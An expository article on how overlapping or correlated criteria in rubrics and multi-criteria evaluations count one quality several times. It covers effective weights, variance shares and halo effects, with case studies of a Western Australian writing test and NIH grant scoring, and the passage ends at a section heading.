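# Overlapping and correlated criteria: how evaluations count the same quality more than once

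## How overlapping criteria count one quality several times

Multi-criteria evaluation means scoring something on several aspects of quality separately and then combining the scores into a total. Teachers use it to mark essays, research funders to rank grant applications, decision analysts to compare sites and policies, statisticians to build country indices, and AI developers to score language models' answers, sometimes to train the models on those scores. Its main appeal is that people can explain and dispute a total made of named parts more easily than a single overall mark. But if two parts respond to the same feature, that feature counts twice in the total and can settle the outcome although nobody meant it to matter so much. This overlap is hard to spot from the list of parts.

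A criterion is one aspect of quality that receives its own score, such as spelling or factual accuracy. A rubric lists the criteria and describes what earns each score. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) describes the typical rubric as a grid in which every criterion has the same number of score levels.

### From scores to a total

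The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xₖ is the score on criterion k, and wₖ is that criterion's stated weight, the share of the total that the designer assigns to it. The weights add up to 1. The UK civil service's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), calls this the standard model for decisions with several objectives and points out that a good score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on another.

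A weight is therefore best read as an exchange rate between criteria. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and style a weight of 0.25, one extra point of accuracy makes up for two lost points of style. Asking people how important a criterion sounds does not reveal this rate. The guide's example is safety, which people can weight very heavily because of its name, even when the best and worst options differ little in safety.

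Suppose an essay rubric gives 25% each to organisation, paragraphing, flow and factual accuracy. Suppose also that the first three marks depend only on how well the writer has structured the essay, and the accuracy mark only on whether the facts are right. Essay A gets 9 out of 10 for each of the three structure criteria and 5 for accuracy, for a total of 8.0. Essay B gets 6 for each of the three and 9 for accuracy, for a total of 6.75. If structure and accuracy counted equally, Essay B would be ahead by 7.5 to 7.0.

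The reversal becomes predictable when one adds up the weights by quality instead of by criterion. Structure then has 75% of the weight and accuracy 25%, even though the stated weights are all the same. A feature's effective weight is its share of the total once one counts every criterion it affects. Whether 75% is too much depends on what the designer wanted. A writing teacher might well want structure to dominate, so this weighting is double counting only if the designer didn't intend it.

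Real criteria seldom depend on a single quality. If aₖ is the fraction of criterion k that depends on structure, the effective weight of structure is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ. Suppose half of the flow mark depends on accuracy, because a reader who notices a false claim finds the essay harder to follow. Structure's effective weight drops to 62.5%, and essay A still leads, by 7.5 to 7.125. The two essays tie only when structure has four sevenths of the weight, about 57%, so even partial overlap can put the wrong essay first.

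### Shares of the variance

The fractions aₖ are a matter of judgement, and two sensible people could disagree about them. What an evaluator does have is a table of scores, from which one can calculate how much each criterion contributes to the differences between totals. The variance share of criterion k is

wₖ Cov(xₖ, S) / Var(S)

Var(S), the variance of the total, measures how widely the totals spread around their average. Cov(xₖ, S), the covariance, measures how much criterion k and the total rise and fall together. The shares add up to 1 because the weighted covariances of the criteria with the total sum to the covariance of the total with itself, which is Var(S). If every essay scores 7 on a criterion, that criterion has a share of zero, whatever its stated weight.

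Suppose an evaluation adds up scores on three equally weighted criteria, each standardised to have a variance of 1. Organisation and flow correlate at 0.8, and accuracy correlates with neither. The equal weights don't affect each criterion's share of the variance, so the plain sum is enough for the calculation. Its variance is 3 from the criteria themselves plus 2 × 0.8 from the correlated pair, or 4.6. Organisation and flow each have a covariance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 with the sum, and accuracy has a covariance of 1. The pair therefore accounts for 3.6/4.6 of the variance, about 78%, although its stated weight is 67%, and accuracy accounts for the other 22%. A perfect correlation would raise the pair's share only to 80%, so at 0.8 the two criteria already act almost like a single criterion with double weight.

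The formula divides the 78% equally between organisation and flow, 39% each, but that split is a convention. A component's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated, as Carlson (2014) shows with a geometric argument in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*. One could also credit organisation with 70%, the share of the variance that it predicts on its own, or with 8%, the share that it adds once the scores for flow and accuracy are known. The 78% for the pair is less ambiguous, because the pair does not correlate with accuracy.

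Test designers use the same formula. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, works through a made-up but realistic test with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions, in which the multiple-choice part is to supply 60% of the score range. Its share of the variance in underlying ability, the part of the scores that would persist over many versions of the test, comes to 58%, which is close to the plan. The free-response part, with 40% of the range, supplies about 68% of the error variance. A part of a test can thus have roughly the intended influence on the signal and far too much on the noise. (Brennan calls these shares "effective weights", which invites confusion with the effective weight of a feature such as structure.)

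Effective weight and variance share can differ considerably even when nothing is ambiguous. If structure and accuracy vary equally and independently across a batch of essays, an effective weight of 75% gives structure a variance share of 90%, because variance scales with the square of the weight (0.75² against 0.25²). The effective weight is the relevant figure for comparing two essays, since it determines how much accuracy makes up for a given lack of structure. The variance share helps explain the order of the whole batch, and it would change with a different batch even if the effective weight stayed the same.

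### Overlap, correlation, halo and preference

A large variance share for a group of criteria is only a reason to look closer, since scores can move together for reasons other than double counting. People easily confuse overlap in meaning, correlation in the population judged, halo effects in the rater, and a failure of preference independence.

Criteria overlap in what they mean, so a careful reader can find the overlap in the rubric before anyone has scored anything. For example, "presents ideas in a logical order" and "is easy to follow" overlap, because a writer who moves one misplaced paragraph to where it belongs scores higher on both. Overlap is less obvious when a list contains both an end and one of the means to it. For an imaginary crisis training centre, the Government Analysis Function accepts indoor and outdoor space as parts of training capacity but rules out the number of trainers,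 which is only one of several ways to raise capacity.

Correlation is a property of the population being measured. Among primary-school pupils, shoe size and reading skill rise together because both increase with age, but in a class of children born in the same month the correlation would mostly disappear. Spelling and range of vocabulary are a more realistic pair for a rubric. Children who read a lot tend to be good at both, yet a child can spell perfectly with a small vocabulary. If a rubric includes both criteria, their joint share of the variance will be large, but each feature still has only the weight the designer gave it, and a child who is good at one and bad at the other still gets the right total. Humphry and Heldsinger argue that criteria for writing may be related because they all concern writing, but that their descriptions should still be free of obvious overlap.

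Criteria can also overlap when their scores hardly correlate. Suppose one criterion is whether an essay states a thesis and another is whether the argument supports the thesis. An essay without a thesis fails both. But if a teacher has drilled a class to open with a thesis, nearly all the pupils pass the first criterion, and the two sets of scores hardly correlate. In an undrilled class scored with the same rubric, more essays lack a thesis and are penalized twice. Small overlaps are hard to detect because they produce only weak correlations. If a shared feature accounts for a tenth of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated criteria, the criteria correlate at only 0.1.

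Halo is correlation between criterion scores that comes from the rater's general impression rather than from the work. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term in 1920, when he revisited a 1915 study. Humphry and Heldsinger recount that estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability in that study all correlated highly and about equally with one another. Thorndike concluded that the raters had formed an overall opinion of each man, as "rather good or rather inferior", which then influenced each separate judgement. An early handbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. The correlation with physique is suspicious because few people would expect a cadet's build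 to be so closely related to his intelligence.

Even so, numbers like these cannot prove halo, because some good qualities really do go together. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research because nobody had cleanly separated true from illusory halo. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the person constant. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson staged two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Viewers of the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while viewers of the cold one found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the tapes, but his accent and looks presumably did not.

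Halo's effect on a total is less obvious than its effect on the separate scores. A rater might score structure and accuracy, placing each mark halfway between the quality in question and the average of the two. If the two qualities are uncorrelated and equally spread, the marks will correlate at 0.6. With equal weights, the total is exactly what it would have been without halo, because each quality loses on one criterion what it gains on the other. With stated weights of 80% for structure and 20% for accuracy, the effective weights become 65% and 35%. If the general impression comes entirely from structure, so that half of the accuracy mark reflects structure, then two equally weighted criteria give structure an effective weight of 75%. This is the same distortion as in the four-criterion rubric, even though the wording of these two criteria doesn't overlap.

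Preference independence holds when the value of a better score on one criterion does not depend on the scores on the others. A weighted sum needs it even if the criteria are distinct, uncorrelated and carefully rated. Suppose a set of first-aid instructions is scored for correctness and clarity. Clarity is valuable if the instructions are correct, but if they are wrong it has no value or even does harm, because more people will manage to follow them. The weighted sum gives the same credit for clarity in both cases, whatever the weights. The Government Analysis Function gives a strict version of the condition, in which the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on the level of a third. The practical test in its guide is to listen for people who are reluctant to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. When that happens, the guide suggests changing the list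 of criteria, which is usually simpler than changing the formula.

### When repetition is legitimate

Repetition is not always a mistake, and psychologists put it into their questionnaires on purpose. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of a scale for the autonomy that employees feel they have at work. Its three items concern working in one's own way, settling how the work gets done, and deciding things for oneself. They ask for nearly the same thing in different words, and that is the idea. The underlying quality is supposed to produce the answers, as in the equation

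xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

where ξ is the autonomy that the employee perceives, λᵢ is the strength with which item i responds to it, and δᵢ is whatever else affects the answer, including plain error. Methodologists call such items reflective measures. They are interchangeable signs of one thing, so one can drop an item without changing what the scale is about, and adding items makes the average steadier. If the quality and the error in a single item have equal variance, half of the variance in that item is noise. In the average of three such items a quarter is noise, and in the average of nine a tenth. This works only as far as the errors are independent. Three marks that one tired rater gives within the same minute will share much of their error, and averaging does little about the part they share.

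In a formative measure the arrow runs the other way, from the items to the total they make up. Edwards's example is overall job satisfaction, composed of satisfaction with the work itself, pay, coworkers, supervisor and chances of promotion. With equal weights, each facet counts for a fifth of the score. Adding a second question about pay raises its share to a third and cuts each of the others to a sixth. The score may well be more reliable, but it now measures a satisfaction in which pay counts for more. In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) trace the distinction to the sociologist H. M. Blalock in 1964 and use stressful life events to show why the direction matters. Changing jobs, divorcing and moving house add to a person's exposure to stress, and it would be odd to call them symptoms of it. Two questions about the same divorce would count it twice without measuring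 the exposure more precisely.

A quick way to check whether an item is a sign of an underlying quality or a constituent part of the thing measured is to imagine leaving it out. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes that dropping a sign lowers reliability somewhat, while dropping a part can redefine the thing measured. Deciding which it is takes an argument about meaning, because high correlations can also come from shared wording or a shared method. Edwards makes the same point about internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a scale correlate positively. He notes that parts of a formative measure may happen to correlate strongly, and that reflective items may correlate weakly just because they are poorly written. An evaluator who sees four criteria rise and fall together therefore can't conclude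 from that alone that they are harmless repetitions of one quality.

Edwards argues, more fundamentally, that formative measurement makes no sense. On this view, a single score for task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues is as ambiguous as the answer to a survey question that asks about all three at once. Stating the weights does not fix this, because the meaning of the score also depends on the variances and covariances of the parts, and the part with the largest spread will dominate. This seems right as an objection to treating such a total as a real trait of a person, and it is another way of stating the variance-share problem.

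This objection has less force when nobody mistakes the total for a measure of a trait. Bollen and Bauldry define composites as exact weighted sums, whose parts need not belong to a single concept and whose coefficients are weights, not causal effects. A rubric's total is such a sum. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper on how psychiatrists define addiction, calls formative models in general "measurement by fiat", meaning that some authority decrees which criteria make up the thing being measured. A funder or an examiner has to reach a decision, and may set the criteria this way. But the weights are then the substance of what they set, and an overlap that shifts the weights changes it without anyone having decided to.

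Most rubrics mix the two kinds of measure. Kruasom describes models with two levels, in which reflective items measure each dimension and the dimensions together form the whole. The essay rubric is one of these. Organisation, paragraphing and flow are, under the assumption made above, interchangeable signs of structure, while structure and accuracy are parts of what the designer means by a good essay. The rubric can therefore include three marks for structure, provided the evaluator averages them before weighing structure against accuracy. If the designer wants the two qualities to count equally, each of the three structure criteria has a weight of one sixth and accuracy has a weight of one half. Essay A then scores 7.0 and essay B 7.5.

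## A state writing test whose nine criteria moved together

In 1999 Western Australia began to test the reading, writing, spelling and numeracy of all pupils aged about 7, 9 and 11. In the writing test each pupil wrote a story, and about 200 trained markers a year scored the stories on nine criteria. The descriptions of the scores came straight from the state's curriculum framework, which divided progress in each subject into eight levels. A 2 for spelling meant spelling at level 2 of the framework, a 2 for vocabulary meant vocabulary at level 2, and so on. Teachers liked the rubric very much, according to Brightpath's *Our research examining rubrics to assess writing*, an undated account by one of the two researchers who went on to take it apart. (Brightpath is the marking tool that the two developed afterwards, so the account isn't disinterested.)

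Humphry and Heldsinger found that pupils' totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for nine 1s, nine 2s and nine 3s. With some 87,000 scripts a year and a scale from 0 to 60, one would expect a smooth curve. About 55% of the pupils got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. In one large high school, about 40% of the pupils had totals between 25 and 29. The same population's results in reading and mathematics had no such peaks. The peaks also didn't match the averages of the year groups, so they didn't simply reflect differences in the children's ages.

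Brightpath puts the peaks near 18, 27 and 36 instead. Both accounts place them at roughly the same points on the scale of estimated ability, so the difference of nine probably reflects only whether the lowest level counted as 0 or as 1. Most of the state's children fell into three groups on a scale with 61 possible totals. Brightpath calls the eight specific marks replications of the ninth, which was an "on-balance judgement" of the whole story.

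### Looking for the cause

Children who write well tend to do well on most criteria, so some agreement between the marks was expected. Humphry and Heldsinger wanted to know why there was so much. They first suspected a halo effect, because markers had to make the on-balance judgement before scoring anything else, and that judgement could easily have influenced the other marks.

To test this, they had 27 markers score 632 scripts, each on only one criterion. Nine people therefore assessed each story, and none knew the others' marks. If the pattern had come from one marker's overall opinion of a story influencing all its marks, it should have disappeared. It didn't, and Humphry and Heldsinger ruled out the general impression as the main source. Brightpath is a little less categorical and says that halo caused some of the consistency. Neither account gives the size of the fall in agreement.

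Separate marking removes only the effect of one marker's individual opinion of a script. If poor spelling makes almost any reader think less of a story's structure, nine markers working alone would all make the same mistake, and their marks would still agree. The trial is therefore evidence against halo in the ordinary sense, but it does not rule out a bias that all the markers share.

The next possible cause was the wording of the criteria. A 2 for form of writing goes to a pupil who "writes a story with a beginning and a complication". A 2 for subject matter requires "some internal consistency of ideas", and a 2 for text organisation requires "two or more connected ideas". A child who writes a beginning and a complication has almost by definition connected two ideas, with some consistency between them. A single improvement in storytelling can therefore earn three points, one on each criterion,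 which is overlap in the strict sense.

Humphry and Heldsinger rewrote the descriptions so that they no longer overlapped directly, and 20 markers tried the new wording on 300 scripts. Most criteria kept the same number of levels. The agreement between marks fell only modestly, though Humphry and Heldsinger again give no figure.

Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) suggests why rewording might achieve so little. Most criteria for written work consist of words, and their boundaries shift with the piece being marked. Criteria that look separate on paper can turn out to be substitutes for one another, or one can turn out to contain another. Drawing on conversations with university teachers, Sadler describes markers who get partway down a list and find that the criteria they have already scored cover nearly everything important in the work.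 On this view, removing shared phrases doesn't guarantee that the criteria will stay distinct when markers use them.

The remaining explanation was the layout of the criteria. All but two of the nine ran from 0 to 7, and Humphry and Heldsinger could see no theory of how children learn to write that would justify this. If a criterion has more levels than a marker can tell apart, the marker has to invent distinctions, and the easiest way is to repeat the score from the other criteria or fall back on an overall impression. If it has too few, the marker can't record obvious differences. Giving criteria the same number of levels also encourages overlapping descriptions.

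Two simulations supported this account. In one, artificial markers tended to repeat a score across criteria with matching levels, and the peaks appeared. In the other, the levels of the different criteria really did line up, but the markers had no tendency to repeat scores, and the peaks did not appear. The second result counts against the idea that children simply move up a level in everything at once. But the simulations don't show why the real markers repeated scores, because halo, shared wording and matching levels would all be programmed as the same tendency to repeat.

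### The new rubric

Humphry and Heldsinger describe how a team then built a rubric based on the scripts themselves. The team compared about 100 sample stories and wrote down the differences in quality they could see for each criterion, without deciding beforehand how many levels there should be. They could distinguish seven levels of vocabulary but only three of paragraphing. The rows below pair each old criterion with its closest successor.

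| Original rubric | Score range | New rubric | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-balance judgement | 0–7 | On-balance judgement | 0–6 |
| Spelling | 0–5 | Spelling | 0–5 |
| Vocabulary | 0–7 | Vocabulary | 0–6 |
| Sentence control | 0–7 | Sentence structure | 0–6 |
| Punctuation | 0–6 | Punctuation of sentences | 0–2 |
| | | Punctuation within sentences | 0–3 |
| Form of writing | 0–7 | Narrative structure | 0–4 |
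| Subject matter | 0–7 | Ideas | 0–5 |
| Text organisation | 0–7 | Paragraphing | 0–2 |
| Purpose and audience | 0–7 | | |
| | | Characterisation and setting | 0–3 |
| Total | 0–60 | Total | 0–42 |

The three peaks had appeared in five successive years. With the new rubric, which markers used on about 72,000 scripts a year, the totals formed a smooth curve with a single peak for three years in a row. The old data included pupils in grade 9 and the new data did not, but Brightpath reports the same bunching in years 3, 5 and 7 alone, so the older pupils can't have caused it.

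The new rubric almost certainly got rid of the peaks, but it is less clear that equal numbers of levels had caused them. Humphry and Heldsinger say that the redesign kept most other features, yet only the on-balance judgement, spelling and vocabulary criteria kept their names. The new rubric dropped purpose and audience, added characterisation and setting, split punctuation in two, and took all its descriptions from a new source.

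The levels also became finer. Each level in the framework was meant to cover about 18 months of an average child's progress, and Brightpath estimates that a pupil could spend about two years of schooling in the range where every criterion was likely to get the same score. It compares this to timing a long race with a stopwatch that shows only minutes. Testing a rubric with the same number of levels for every criterion, but with finer descriptions based on real scripts, would have separated the two explanations. Humphry and Heldsinger report no such trial.

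Their own experiment with separate marking also suggests that the number of levels mattered less than what the levels described. A marker who scores only spelling can't fall into giving the same number for every criterion. If the pattern persisted anyway, the old levels must have been sorting children into the same broad groups on each criterion.

The smooth curve is weak evidence that markers had begun to judge each criterion independently. A marker with complete halo would form one impression of a story and derive every mark from it. On the old rubric, this marker would give every criterion the same score, as far as the ranges allow, so only eight totals would be possible, most of them nine points apart. On the new rubric, the marker would have to convert the same impression to scales of different lengths. If the levels are evenly spaced and the marker always picks the nearest one, 18 totals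 are possible, with gaps of at most five points. Some ordinary marking error would then make the peaks hard to see, even though the marker still made only one judgement per story.

A better test would compare the correlations between criteria under the two rubrics. Humphry and Heldsinger rely instead on what markers told them and on the scoring patterns, but their reliability figures offer some indirect evidence.

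### Why the worse rubric looked more reliable

The index of internal reliability was about 0.96 for the old rubric and 0.94 for the new one. Humphry and Heldsinger warn against concluding from this that the redesign made the test slightly less reliable, because halo inflates the index.

An index of this kind counts any variance that marks on different criteria share as signal. If writing ability and independent error each contribute a variance of 1 to every mark, the average of nine marks is one tenth noise, as before, and its reliability is 0.90. Suppose the marker also forms a mistaken impression of the story, which adds a shared variance of 0.25 to all nine marks. The index counts this impression as part of the child's ability and rises to 0.92, while the share of the variance that really comes from ability falls to 0.73. A second marker with a different impression would reveal the problem,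 which can't be detected from the first marker's scores alone.

One can also work backwards. For n equally spread marks with an average correlation of r, the standard formula is

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.96 with nine criteria implies an average correlation of about 0.73, and 0.94 with ten criteria implies about 0.61. These figures are rough because the study's index comes from a different statistical model. Part of the drop may also come from the shorter scales, because marks out of 2 can't correlate as closely as marks out of 7. The criteria probably did move together less than before, but they still moved together a good deal.

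Humphry and Heldsinger's other evidence is a study in which 20 judges each compared about 100 pairs of scripts and decided which script in each pair was better. The resulting scale correlated at 0.921 with scores from the new rubric. This is good evidence that the total puts scripts in a sensible order. We can learn little from it about the separate criteria, because the marker with complete halo would also agree closely with judges of overall quality. Without a matching figure for the old rubric, the correlation also can't show that the new one is better.

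### Levels as weights, and the ninth criterion

The redesign also changed the criteria's weights, which matters more for double counting than the shape of the curve. When an evaluator adds up the marks, the highest mark on a criterion acts as its weight. Form of writing, subject matter, text organisation, and purpose and audience together supplied 28 of the old rubric's 60 points, or 47%. Narrative structure, ideas, paragraphing, and characterisation and setting together supply 14 of the new rubric's 42, or 33%. Spelling and punctuation together rose from 18% to 24%.

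Some of this may have been a useful correction, since three of the old storytelling criteria overlapped so much. But the new weights depend on how many levels the team could tell apart. Paragraphing counts for less than 5% because the team could distinguish only three levels of it, and that number doesn't reflect how much paragraphing matters to a story. A designer who wants to set each criterion's levels independently and also choose its weight has to rescale the marks before adding them.

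The redesign kept the on-balance judgement and raised its share of the total from 7 points in 60 (about 12%) to 6 in 42 (about 14%). This judgement adds a mark for the whole to the marks for the parts. Sadler calls this "double counting", because an overall assessment necessarily includes things that the other criteria cover.

How much the on-balance mark distorts the total depends on what the markers respond to. If they weigh spelling, vocabulary and the rest in the same proportions as the rubric does, it leaves the balance between them unchanged. If half of the on-balance judgement depends on spelling, the effective weight of spelling in the new rubric rises from 12% to 19%. Humphry and Heldsinger explain that the rubric includes the criterion because markers may find a story better than the sum of its parts. That is a fair reason, but it would justify a mark for whatever the other criteria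 miss, and the markers had to judge the whole story instead.

### One rater or several

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, measured how much of the agreement between criteria comes from having one person give all the marks. They worked for the testing company Pearson and used 2,000 answers to a seventh-grade expository writing task. Six groups of 40 raters scored every answer on scales from 0 to 3. Four groups each scored a single criterion: development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling and grammar. A fifth group scored all four, and a sixth gave one overall mark. Two randomly chosen raters from each group scored each essay, and the researchers added their scores together.

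Correlations between the four criteria ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters scored all four, and from 0.42 to 0.63 when different raters scored each one. The average fell from about 0.67 to about 0.54, so roughly four fifths of the correlation remained when a rater's opinion of one criterion could not affect the mark for another.

This makes the Western Australian result less surprising. Separate marking there may well have reduced the agreement by a similar amount and still left the pattern easy to see. That would also be consistent with both the published paper, which stresses that the pattern stayed, and Brightpath's statement that halo had contributed something.

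Halo was still large enough to damage discriminant validity, which is the evidence that criteria actually measure different things when they are meant to. Marks for organisation from the group that scored everything correlated more strongly with that group's marks for development (0.73) and voice (0.75) than with the specialists' marks for organisation (0.65).

Lai and colleagues then tried to separate the sources of agreement with structural equation models, which explain observed scores by quantities that nobody observes directly. In their fuller model, each score has three parts:

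x = λT + μM + e

T is the quality that the criterion names, such as organisation, M is a factor common to all scores from the same scoring arrangement, and e is error. The coefficients λ and μ measure how strongly the score responds to T and M respectively. The model with M fitted the data significantly better than one without it. Including M also lowered the estimated correlations between the four underlying qualities, from a range of 0.75 to 1.00 to a range of −0.11 to 0.66. In the group that scored everything, M had between four and six times the variance of any single quality. Organisation was most closely tied to M, and conventions least.

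Lai and colleagues interpreted M in that group as halo. But they found it odd that the specialists' scores also had a common factor, and that it correlated at 0.91 with the other group's. The specialists' factor had about twice the variance of any single quality, and it can't come from one person's impression of an essay, because the scores came from separate raters. A simpler explanation is that both factors consist largely of general writing ability, plus any bias that most readers share. If so, the model removes real quality along with the halo, and the correlations it leaves between the criteria are too low.

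The second part of the study avoids this problem by leaving out the raters who scored everything. Lai and colleagues used only the specialists' scores and the overall marks to examine how many distinct qualities the scores measured. After correction for error, organisation and voice correlated at 0.99, development and voice at 0.87, and development and organisation at 0.82. Conventions was somewhat more distinct, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.83.

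The four-factor model fit best by one measure, but models with one and two factors were nearly tied for best by another measure that penalises complexity more heavily. Lai and colleagues concluded that at most two factors could be distinguished, conventions and everything else, and these correlated at 0.85. A rubric that weighted the four criteria equally would therefore give three quarters of the total to the three besides conventions, which trained specialists could barely tell apart.

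These results don't prove that voice and organisation are the same thing. The essays came from one task and one age group, and a four-point scale can hide small differences. Rubric designers face the same practical problem either way, because scoring the criteria separately takes four times as many raters (which matters less when AI models do the scoring) and still leaves most of the correlation.

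### What spreads from one mark to another

A study of trainee teachers gives a better idea of the bias that separate raters could share. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (2026), Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues had 200 trainees mark stories by sixth-graders learning English as a foreign language. Each trainee marked four stories on nine criteria. For each criterion, the researchers used two experienced experts' marks on all nine to predict the trainee's mark. If the trainees had judged punctuation only by punctuation, the experts' marks for vocabulary would have added nothing to the prediction.

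The experts' marks for vocabulary and for spelling each predicted the trainees' marks on seven of the other eight criteria. On three criteria, the experts' marks for that same criterion no longer significantly predicted the trainees' marks once the other eight were in the model. For the trainees' marks on grammatical complexity, for instance, the coefficients were 0.32 for vocabulary, 0.22 for spelling and 0.12 for punctuation, while the coefficient for complexity itself, 0.16, was not significant. A simple comparison of the trainees' and experts' marks for complexity would have missed this, because they correlated fairly well (0.50).

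The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of effective weights. In a sum of the nine standardised marks, vocabulary and spelling account for about half of the sum of the coefficients. A school that weighted all nine marks equally would believe it was giving these two criteria 22% of the weight.

The exact figures call for some caution. Most of the trainees had never marked an English text before. There were only 34 stories, and the model allowed for differences between trainees but not between stories, so the smaller effects are less certain than they look. The direction of the effects is more certain. Trüb and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed only an essay's spelling, and its marks for argument, grammar, vocabulary and task completion changed too.

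Every reader can see spelling mistakes, so they could plausibly bias scores even when the criteria are marked separately. Lai and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, because conventions was the criterion most weakly related to their common factor. But their essays came from a school test whose writers were not beginners in English, so mistakes may have interfered with reading less often.

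Sadler describes how marks can agree for reasons unrelated to perception. Some teachers decide on the overall grade first and then distribute points among the criteria to match it. Others score each criterion honestly, then adjust the scores when the total doesn't match their overall judgment. Because the total comes first, the stated weights have little influence on it. Overlap between criteria doesn't harm the ranking either, but the separate marks are no longer evidence for it, and a student who uses them to decide what to improve may work on the wrong thing. Sadler's evidence is testimony, and he doesn't estimate how common the practice is.

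### How far the case generalises

Humphry and Heldsinger also saw many repeated scores, sometimes without clear peaks, in other Australian state tests and in teachers' own assessments, but they do not claim to have shown that their findings hold elsewhere. Australia based its national writing test on the new rubric. Humphry (2020) then returned to the national rubrics in *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing*, whose first topic is "Rating tendencies and superfluous information".

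*A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* (Ellison, 2026) examined 63 studies from higher education and found that they described their rubrics too inconsistently to show whether any rubric design works well everywhere.

Criteria don't always correlate strongly. In *Checking Your Analytic Performance Rubrics for a Halo Effect*, Sheppard (2019) checked 122 rubrics she had completed for discussions led by students of English. She had scored five criteria, including comprehensibility, the inclusion of other participants, and timing and organisation. The highest correlation between any two was 0.34, and several were close to zero. Her criteria referred to fairly different things a student does in a discussion, whereas most of the criteria in the writing tests referred to the same few paragraphs. Her students were also all at a similar level of English, which would lower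 the correlations whatever the rubric. The check takes only a spreadsheet, and she recommends collecting at least 50 completed rubrics before trusting the result.

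## US medical research grants: from five scored criteria to two

Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, score an application on several criteria, then give an overall score by judgement rather than by adding up the criterion scores. NIH's records cover far more cases than the writing studies, so they show fairly precisely how much each criterion affects the overall score without set weights. In January 2025, NIH cut the number of scored criteria from five to two.

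### Five scores and a separate judgement

From 2009 until the change, three reviewers usually scored each application on five criteria, from 1 (best) to 9. Significance covered the importance of the problem and what solving it would change. Innovation covered new concepts and methods, and approach covered the design, methods and analysis. Investigators and environment covered the research team and the institution where it would work. Each reviewer also gave a preliminary overall impact score on the same scale, rating how likely the project was to have a powerful and lasting influence on its field.

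NIH told reviewers to weigh the criteria as they saw fit, and an application did not have to be strong on all of them (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020, *NIH peer review*). *Scoring & Summary Statements*, an archived page from one of NIH's institutes, describes the score as "ultimately a gestalt". The preliminary overall scores largely determined which half of the applications a panel would discuss. After the discussion, every eligible panel member gave a final overall score. NIH averaged these scores and multiplied by ten, so final scores ran from 10 to 90.

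### What the overall score depended on

In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013 for NIH's main type of research grant, the R01, and a close equivalent. Scores on all five criteria were positively correlated with one another, from 0.55 between significance and environment to 0.75 between investigators and environment. The ten correlations average 0.64, about as high as in the writing tests.

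Eblen and colleagues attribute this to good applications tending to do well on everything. That is surely part of it, but the same reviewers gave all five scores, so the data can't separate real quality from a halo effect. The investigator and environment scores may be highly correlated for the same two reasons. Strong scientists tend to work at well-equipped institutions, and a famous name can also make both look better. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award*, which covers a grant for young researchers, reports a correlation of 0.63 between the mentor and environment scores and offers the first explanation.

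Eblen and colleagues then used the five scores to predict the final overall score of the 71,651 applications that panels had discussed, and the scores accounted for 74.8% of the variation. Erosheva and colleagues ran a similar analysis of individual reviewers' preliminary scores, using 7,471 reviews of 2,566 applications from 2014 to 2016. The table gives the change in overall score associated with a one-point change in each criterion when the other four stay the same. Both sets of estimates are on the 1-to-9 scale, and the correlations come from the earlier study.

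| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Effect of one point, Eblen and colleagues | Effect of one point, Erosheva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Approach had the largest effect on the overall score in both studies, more than twice that of significance. Correlated criteria can make such estimates unreliable, but the larger study had enough applications that the margin of error for approach was only about 0.01. Environment correlated with the overall score but had almost no effect once the other four scores were taken into account.

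The larger study's estimates imply that approach supplies about 68% of the variance that the five criteria jointly explain, significance 21%, innovation 7%, investigators 4% and environment roughly none. These figures are rough because the published spreads cover all applications, while the estimated effects cover only the discussed ones. If NIH had added up the five scores, investigators and environment would have supplied about a third of the variance in the totals. Reviewers therefore gave these two criteria, the most closely correlated pair, much less influence than an equally weighted sum would have. This may have been partly because most applications got excellent marks on both, which left little to separate them.

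Eblen and colleagues also found that applications with good scores on both approach and significance did better than the separate effects would predict, which bears on preference independence. If the model measures each score from its average, as its intercept suggests, a one-point improvement in approach was worth about 0.84 points when significance was a point better than average, and 0.68 when it was a point worse. Reviewers apparently cared more about good methods when the question was important, which seems sensible.

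The criterion scores also did not fully explain the overall score. In an early analysis, Jeremy Berg, a former director of NIH's institute for general medical sciences, found that the best-weighted combination of criterion scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall score, explaining about 61% of its variance.

### Double counting without a sum

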